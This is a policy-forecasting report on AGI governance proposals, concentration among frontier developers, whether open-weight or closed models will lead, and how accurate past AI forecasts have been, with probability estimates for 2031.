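Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a single project that no one country would fully control. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their role in making chips. Members would ban training runs above $10^{27}$ operations unless the project approved them.

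The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% between them, and other countries and investors the rest. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies and individuals who invested would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Choosing a developer or releasing a model would need two thirds of the votes. The United States and all the other founders together would have at least 67%, so they could make these decisions without support from other countries. Every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, though the author thinks the United States might refuse to accept this.

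The ban would need constant revision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, a model that takes $10^{27}$ operations in 2027 would take about $10^{25}$ in 2031, a hundredth of the limit. The draft allows the project to change the limit, but each reduction would bring more universities and companies under its control, so the legal monopoly would become harder to enforce as compute requirements fall.

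The author is less sure of the idea than when they wrote the note, because they now expect automated research to accelerate progress less and companies with ordinary commercial motives to do more safety work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled is a reason to reconsider the lower expectation for automated research.

### Leaving AGI to companies that anyone can invest in

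*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Foreign investors would then have something to lose if the project failed, and a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The plan could start at once because it relies on existing company law.

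Bostrom argues that open investment would spread benefits more widely than a US government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He guesses that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Open investment would therefore be less unequal, but both options would be extremely unequal and give poor countries very little say.

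Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If the founders' special shares made up 1% of the total and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants votes spread widely too, but founders might not agree to that.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or many, so his proposal mainly concerns who owns AI. Some recent developments fit it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 President Trump also said the US government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A small stake would give the government a share of the profits without necessarily giving it control, but a large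 one could make foreign investors doubt that their property was safe, which is the fear Bostrom wants to remove.

### Decisions that trends don't capture

A forecast for 2031 could extend every trend in this section correctly and still be wrong, because a few people can override those trends. Incrussia reports that Claude Fable 5 was temporarily withdrawn in June 2026 after the US imposed export restrictions over possible vulnerabilities in the model. Buyers lost one of their few frontier suppliers, although training costs and chip ownership had not changed.

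Companies have made such decisions too. Anthropic recently delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Congress to consider a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

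These proposals would affect concentration in different ways. If the leaders had to stop at a fixed level of capability, followers would catch up, and the number of developers within five points of the top would rise. But legal control would become more concentrated, because someone would have to decide when the leaders could continue. A waiting period would also help followers catch up if it bound only the largest developers, but it would mostly preserve the current ranking if it bound everyone.

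The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories have since agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have completed a review of its compliance by an independent board committee. These commitments don't reduce the number of developers, but the audits could give officials information they would need to write binding rules later.

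The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI risks while continuing to compete. In September they agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and to a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By 20 November Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this wouldn't affect the competition between the two countries, and the tighter chip restrictions came in the same week. A joint project still looks very unlikely.

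Altman has described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relies on a report by The Information. In the first, which he reportedly prefers, an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy would leave several developers in business. In the second, the leading labs could merge or work through one consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, one company could use self-improving AI to overpower all the others, an outcome he called "terrible". He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors.

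### Putting a probability on it

Whether the US government should take over AI companies is already a political dispute. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. The R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a takeover and says that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. Neither essay shows how likely a takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson call centralisation plausible but not inevitable, but give no probability. A news search found no published probability of nationalisation, but it didn't cover forecasting sites such as Metaculus, which may have one. It also didn't look separately for forecasts of mergers.

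An adviser can still estimate whether three or fewer developers will be within five ECI points of the top at the end of 2031. If $q$ is the chance of a single Western project by then, and $m$ is the chance that the ordinary market leaves three or fewer, then

$$P(\text{three or fewer}) \approx q + (1-q)\,m$$

This assumes that a single Western project would leave at most two other developers within five points, most likely Chinese ones. The frontier has about three developers now, and staying within four months of the leader would take about half the leader's budget, so 60% is a reasonable guess for $m$. With 10% for $q$, the estimate is 64%. Doubling $q$ to 20% raises the estimate only to 68%, while lowering $m$ to 40% reduces it to 46%. No record of past forecasts supports any of these inputs.

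The value of $q$ hardly affects the estimate, but it matters for the government's contract. Three competing suppliers and one state-run project would both count as "three or fewer", but the benefits office could switch to another supplier after being cut off only if there were competitors.

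## Estimating whether open or closed models will lead

A benefits office that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it even if every supplier cuts the office off. How good this fallback is depends on how close open models stay to closed ones. Forecasts of that are hard to compare, because people who say one side will "dominate" may mean that it will have the most capable model, be used the most, earn the most revenue, or be the default choice in most countries. At the end of 2026, which side dominates depends on which of these meanings is used.

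Closed models lead on capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of benchmarks suited to comparisons over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337.

Open models lead in use, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens there in August were open, seven of them Chinese. By early December, Chinese developers had 73% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), citing CNBC. But not all Chinese models are open. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is available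 only through Alibaba's own service, as TecAdmin notes. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people's direct use of ChatGPT or Claude.

Closed models earn far more money than open ones. Anthropic alone had passed $65 billion in annualised revenue by August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Heavy use doesn't necessarily bring in much revenue. On OpenRouter, paid tokens rose 44-fold between January and November, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%.

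Whether open or closed models are the default choice in most countries depends on whether one counts developers or the general public. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, and closed models led only in Western Europe and South America. Among the general public, American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Lowy Institute analysis cited by UA.News, and the most popular American apps run closed models. Neither the survey totals nor the download share shows how many countries favor each kind.

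### How Epoch measures the lag

Epoch AI measures the open-model lag for each day in a period and averages the results. For each day, it takes the open model with the highest ECI score so far and finds the latest date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to late May 2026, when the gap in scores averaged 8 points.

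The last two figures seem to conflict. If the frontier gains about 15 points a year, 8 points should take

$$\frac{8}{15} \times 12 \approx 6.4 \text{ months}$$

The phrase "not significantly better" explains the difference. ECI scores have margins of error, so Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the models' scores each time. If the open model beats the older closed one in at least 5% of these resamples, Epoch treats it as having caught up, even though it is probably still worse. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months above.

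Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, lower than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. But Epoch's intervals for the two models overlap, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi and from 151 to 161 for Gemini. Kimi may well score higher than Gemini in more than 5% of the resamples, which would be enough for Epoch to count it as level.

Open models are four months behind the newest closed model they might plausibly match and six months behind the newest one they outscore. A government that needs a minimum level of capability should plan for a six-month lag.

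The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the second period lasted only five months and the gap changes with every release. According to Mozilla, the gap had narrowed to five points by 1 September. Raschka measured the lag on the day each open model's weights became public, and found 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. After a release, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December.

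All these figures compare released models, and closed developers often finish a model months before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training. They estimate that Anthropic may have taken 114 days to turn its Mythos model into the public Fable 5. Adding 114 days to Epoch's four to six months puts open models roughly eight to ten months behind closed developers' private models, or somewhat less if open developers also hold models back.

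### How the gap varies by skill

Open models do best on public tests, which any developer can prepare for. When Amazon (2026) released its own open model, Ergo, it compared models on public benchmarks and on tasks from its businesses, which it keeps out of training data. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces a longer table from Moonshot.

| Test and who reported it | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
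|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public programming tasks (Amazon) | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Private tasks from Amazon's businesses (Amazon) | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing (Amazon) | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2, analysis of financial documents (Moonshot) | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| ExploitBench, cyberattack skills (Moonshot) | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 |

Kimi beats Claude Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on the public programming test but trails it by almost 27 on Amazon's private one. Amazon chose the private tasks, and its own model, Ergo, came first among the open models, so its ranking of open models deserves some suspicion. Amazon has less reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails closed models, although it also sells access to Claude.

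Results from ordinary use are similar. Agent Arena rates models on signals from real work sessions, such as users' complaints and failed commands. ITHome reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and 13th overall.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That estimate doesn't apply to other skills, partly because some developers make their open models worse at cyberattacks on purpose. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The published model solved 81% of the problems in one of Moonshot's own cyber tests, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. A benefits office would lose nothing from weaker cyber skills. It would do better to test the models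 on its own old letters, since neither the cyber lag nor the average lag is a good guide to how well they would handle them.

### The lag that was due to reach zero on 3 December

In June 2026 a chart going around on Twitter showed how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the data and found that it reached zero on about that date. He meant the prediction as a joke, and then repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. The average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

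The forecast date, 3 December, has now passed. The leading open model that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three months behind the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The flat average was a better forecast than the line, but it was still about two months too high.

The line failed for reasons that apply to other forecasts of this kind. A straight line continues past zero, so this one would have put open models well ahead by mid-2027, even though copying the leader doesn't provide a way to overtake it. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its index between versions, so part of the trend may have come from the choice of tests.

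Readers could easily make the same mistake with figures published by Mozilla. It estimates from METR's data that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about August 2027. But METR's latest doubling time for frontier models is 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would never catch up.

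### Who pays for open models

Competing near the frontier costs billions of dollars, but a developer that publishes its model's weights lets any cloud company run the model and sell access to it. Competition between these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing, which leaves little for the developer. Moonshot tries to recover some of the money through its licence. Metro Libre reports that a company must sign a separate agreement if it sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year.

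Some companies still gain by giving models away because they sell something people need to run them. Nathan Lambert argues in *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that Nvidia has the best one because more open models mean more customers for its chips. Amazon's release of Ergo suggests that cloud companies have a similar reason, since Ergo runs on Amazon's chips in Amazon's data centres, although customers may also run it elsewhere.

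Start-ups publish models to attract users and investors without needing a sales force. Governments sometimes fund open models. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

Open models are often, but not always, cheaper than closed ones. The million letters would cost $36,000 with Claude Fable 5.2, $9,000 with Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's list price, and $3,500 with Ergo at Amazon's. With Qwen4-Max, a closed model, they would cost $5,250, less than with Kimi. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which according to Mozilla was the first list-price rise for an open model.

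Running a large open model in-house is also expensive because it takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Developers in Mozilla's survey named computing costs as a problem more often than poor performance (27% against 17%), and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

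### Distillation and learning from users

Open developers can keep up on smaller budgets partly through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as it would with any other text. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about 200,000 dollars at Fable 5.2's output price, far less than it costs to work out how to train a model that can write them.

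Distillation is harder when the student model has to learn to act as an agent. It can imitate a finished answer, but to become good at long tasks it also needs to practise in simulated workplaces, with tools and a way to check the result. Closed developers build these training environments themselves and can easily keep them private.

Closed developers can also learn from their customers' corrections, but Moonshot gets none when a company runs Kimi on its own servers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls this the first clear technical area where closed developers can dominate. He thinks distillation helps Chinese developers, but doesn't expect restrictions on it to decide the race.

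### Lambert's bets and the case for convergence

Lambert expects American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, though he is surprised that their much larger computing budgets haven't already widened the gap. He bets that open developers will keep pace on established benchmarks, while closed models win the market for assistants to office workers, who constantly give them new kinds of problems. Open models should gain ground in repetitive automated tasks. A benefits office could therefore do well using an open model to sort letters, even if closed models take the lead Lambert expects.

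Cloutier and colleagues instead divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. That time roughly halved from each era to the next. Open models needed nearly 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents.

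Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the people who drew the trend also chose the eras, models and benchmarks. In the third era, open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the team's own tests. Still, open models caught up faster in the third era than in either of the earlier ones, which counts against the view that the gap will widen.

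The two sides disagree less about which models are better to work with. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. Lambert also thinks closed models have useful qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

Evidence on professional work is mixed. On GDPval-AA, a test of such work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, an expected win rate of about 63% in direct comparisons. In Moonshot's later table, which used a slightly newer version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by only 20 points, or about 53%. The narrower gap counts against Lambert's bet, while Amazon's private tasks and Agent Arena count in its favour. Fable 5.2 came out after Moonshot's comparison and may have widened the gap again.

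Lambert's prediction about funding will take longer to test. He expects Chinese open developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps by the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If the trouble started in December 2026, their models would begin to fall behind between March and September 2027, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November doesn't count against his prediction.

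### Companies that changed course

Anyone forecasting the lag also has to assume that somebody will keep publishing strong models, and companies have often changed their minds about doing so. Meta was the best-known Western supporter of open weights while it published the Llama models. In April 2026 it replaced them with the closed Muse Spark, then returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. Meta no longer leads among open models, however. In Amazon's tests, an open model listed as "Muse Spark Open" scored 28 on the private tasks, compared with 59 for Kimi.

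OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one scores 141 on the ECI, while GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scores 150. That put the open model about seven months behind OpenAI's best. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* doesn't count the release as a return to open frontier models, partly because of this gap.

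The French company Mistral published the weights of its first model in 2023 but later kept some of its larger models closed. Mistral Large 4 has open weights, but it scored 39 on Amazon's private tasks.

Chinese developers provide most of the strongest open models, but their release policies differ. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their flagship models, whereas Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models and has kept its Max models closed. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it released the weights. If competitors undercut its prices, it could lengthen that delay to several months and still call the model open.

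If Chinese developers had stopped publishing models before Kimi K3.1 Pro and their other recent releases, open models would have lagged the closed frontier by about six months instead of three. On 3 December, Ergo was the best American open model, and Raschka put it 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Government policy

The American and Chinese governments have both favoured open models so far. America's AI Action Plan calls them strategically valuable, because a country that supplies the models other people build on gains influence over technical standards. The Chinese State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem, though neither plan requires companies to publish anything.

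Washington's support for open models has limits. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter in July 2026 against undue restrictions on open models. Mozilla reports that by September Washington had considered a ban and decided against it. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open models in critical infrastructure, national security and other sensitive systems unless independent evaluators have checked the safeguards. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that Amazon's customers were already asking for American open models because they were unsure they would keep access to foreign ones.

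Lambert thinks a general ban is impossible to enforce because another country could train a similar model and publish it. He is probably right about private users, who can download a model from anywhere. A government can enforce a ban on its own offices much more easily, so a benefits office that relies on Kimi could still have to replace it.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026 for $12.9 billion. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*, the Justice Department has asked how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors and is concerned that it would give Nvidia control of a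 key distribution point. Nvidia could, for example, make models easier to run on its own chips than on anyone else's.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face independent and not to favour its own hardware. The company's future policy became harder to predict in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. He had agreed the deal and was one of the industry's strongest supporters of open models. On 4 December Nvidia was still aiming to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Whatever happens to the site, an office can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the weights and the licence.

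### The odds for 2031

The question set for 2031 was whether the best open model will score at least as high on the ECI as the best closed model did a year earlier. Today's lag of three to six months would pass easily, so the main risk is that developers near the frontier stop publishing their best models. If the chance that at least one of them continues is 70%, the chance of a yes is 90% in that case and 20% otherwise, the total is

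$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 69\%$$

These inputs are guesses. Lowering the first from 70% to 50% reduces the total to 55%, and raising it to 90% increases the total to 83%. Faster progress could also make a year's lag a larger gap in capability, since closed models could improve much more in that time.

An open model that leads outright in 2031 is much less likely. Lambert thinks it would take either a scientific breakthrough that the leading closed developers didn't learn about or a halt in progress at the frontier. Governments could also cause it by blocking the release of the best closed models, leaving the public with older closed models and whatever open developers had published. An adviser might reasonably give these three routes a combined probability of 5 to 10%.

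## Checking how well past forecasts did

The 69% for open models and the 64% for three or fewer developers at the frontier are guesses, as are many of the published dates for AGI. The government can judge how much weight to give them by checking how earlier guesses turned out, but few people have scored forecasts that looked five or more years ahead. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found many old forecasts too vague to judge, and a study it had commissioned ran into some of the same problems.

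### Tetlock's tests of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists gave probabilities for political and economic events one, three or five years away, some in their own fields and some outside them. In their own fields, they struggled to beat specialists from other fields. They also struggled to beat a rule that used past frequencies as its forecasts, at least for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects some readers' conclusion that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and adds that the book had no direct evidence on forecasts beyond five years.

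Their own paper does. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, and in 1997 he asked 34, how likely each of 21 candidates (nearly all of them countries) was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders. He chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and by 2022 he could score every answer. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

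| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "nothing changes" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "nothing changes" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists did far better than the rule of always predicting no change. At five years they tied with it, mainly because Pakistan was the only candidate to become a declared nuclear power within five years of either survey. The specialists had given Pakistan a 58% chance on average and the other forecasters 38%, while both groups gave the candidates that didn't change 5% or less. A defence ministry would therefore have learned much more from the specialists' five-year forecasts than from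 the rule, even though the two scored the same. On borders, specialists and other forecasters did equally well, and both beat the rule at every range.

The questions may have been easy. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to something that happened than to something that didn't. On questions about nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists did this 97% of the time and generalists 89%. The follow-up attributes these high figures to a mix of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

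The two surveys also had only 15 nuclear specialists between them, and they spent about a minute on each country. So Tetlock has good evidence that some people can forecast five years ahead on things that change slowly, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, but the leading AI model changes within weeks.

The paper also shows that one rare event can change which forecasters score better. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse on the nuclear-war questions, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73. A forecaster who dismisses an unlikely event will have a good record until it happens, and AGI could be such an event for the people most sceptical of it.

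### AI forecasts made in 2020 and 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined year-by-year history of AI from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a different author, grades 35 of its predictions for the first three years as 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. (The published totals for partly right and wrong are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share graded completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, so accuracy was again lower for more distant years.

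This is impressive, but it is hard to say how impressive. Kokotajlo wrote a story without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Nobody has worked out how many of the 35 predictions a simple rule would have got right either. People also graded this essay because it had done well, while other people's bad guesses from 2021 have mostly gone ungraded. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which says Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, was written by a contributor to his next scenario. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo evaluates his own predictions for the final years.

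The same month, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned numerical forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. He asked for the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, which consists of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Both outcomes were far outside the range they had thought likely.

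Their longer forecast was even further off. They expected MATH scores to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and AI reached that level three years early. He had also paid the forecasting team Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave roughly a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, and by June 2023 the record was already 69.6%.

Luck affected the first of these results. Google published its 50.3% on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been judged too optimistic. On another question, AI improved more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to fool it.

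Cotra's biological-anchors report of 2020 allows a different check, because it forecast the inputs to AI and not just a date. A retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that she and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years the difference compounds to

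$$\frac{3.0^5}{1.3^5} \approx 65$$

so someone who had the money and the chips exactly right would still have underestimated effective compute 65-fold. The low figure came mainly from one paper on a single image-recognition task.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test so far. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The institute later scored the 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For AI, the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

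| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores at once, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result was typically just under three times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make all four together more than 60 times as likely under the experts' numbers, which would be overwhelming evidence for listening to the experts.

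The experts may also have done better partly because they were optimistic about progress, which happened to be right for this subject. In climate technology, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

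Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the first rule, but it didn't beat the second. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which suit simple rules. Still, an adviser with a forecast for 2031 should be able to explain why it is better than extending the past trend.

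Metaculus has a somewhat better record by its own account. It analyzed all its AI questions and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. The evidence doesn't cover forecasts five years ahead, though. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 AI questions that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, some of which looked more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers, all not much more than four years after the questions were commissioned.

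Forecasters can learn from a miss. After the 2021 forecasts failed, Steinhardt made his own forecasts on two questions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both outcomes fell well within his expected range. He ranks himself level with Metaculus, ahead of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, and ranks Hypermind last. However, he graded his own forecasts, and the comparison covers only those two questions over a single year.

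### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have predicted AI progress reasonably well one year ahead. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasts were also close for software engineering and AI research, but about 13 points too low for simple computer use. The largest error was in cybersecurity, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

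LEAP's panelists have greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress on some questions. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented there that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the set's 15 problems and that earlier models had already solved three between them, which makes the result look less dramatic.

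Another LEAP forecast looks likely to fail soon. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours during the survey, which is about 1.4 doublings short of eight. Those doublings would take less than six months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and less than ten months if it doubles every seven.

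The broadest recent comparison is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, looked back over 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. Some of his examples concern money and ordinary work:

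| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most LEAP panelists: people use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

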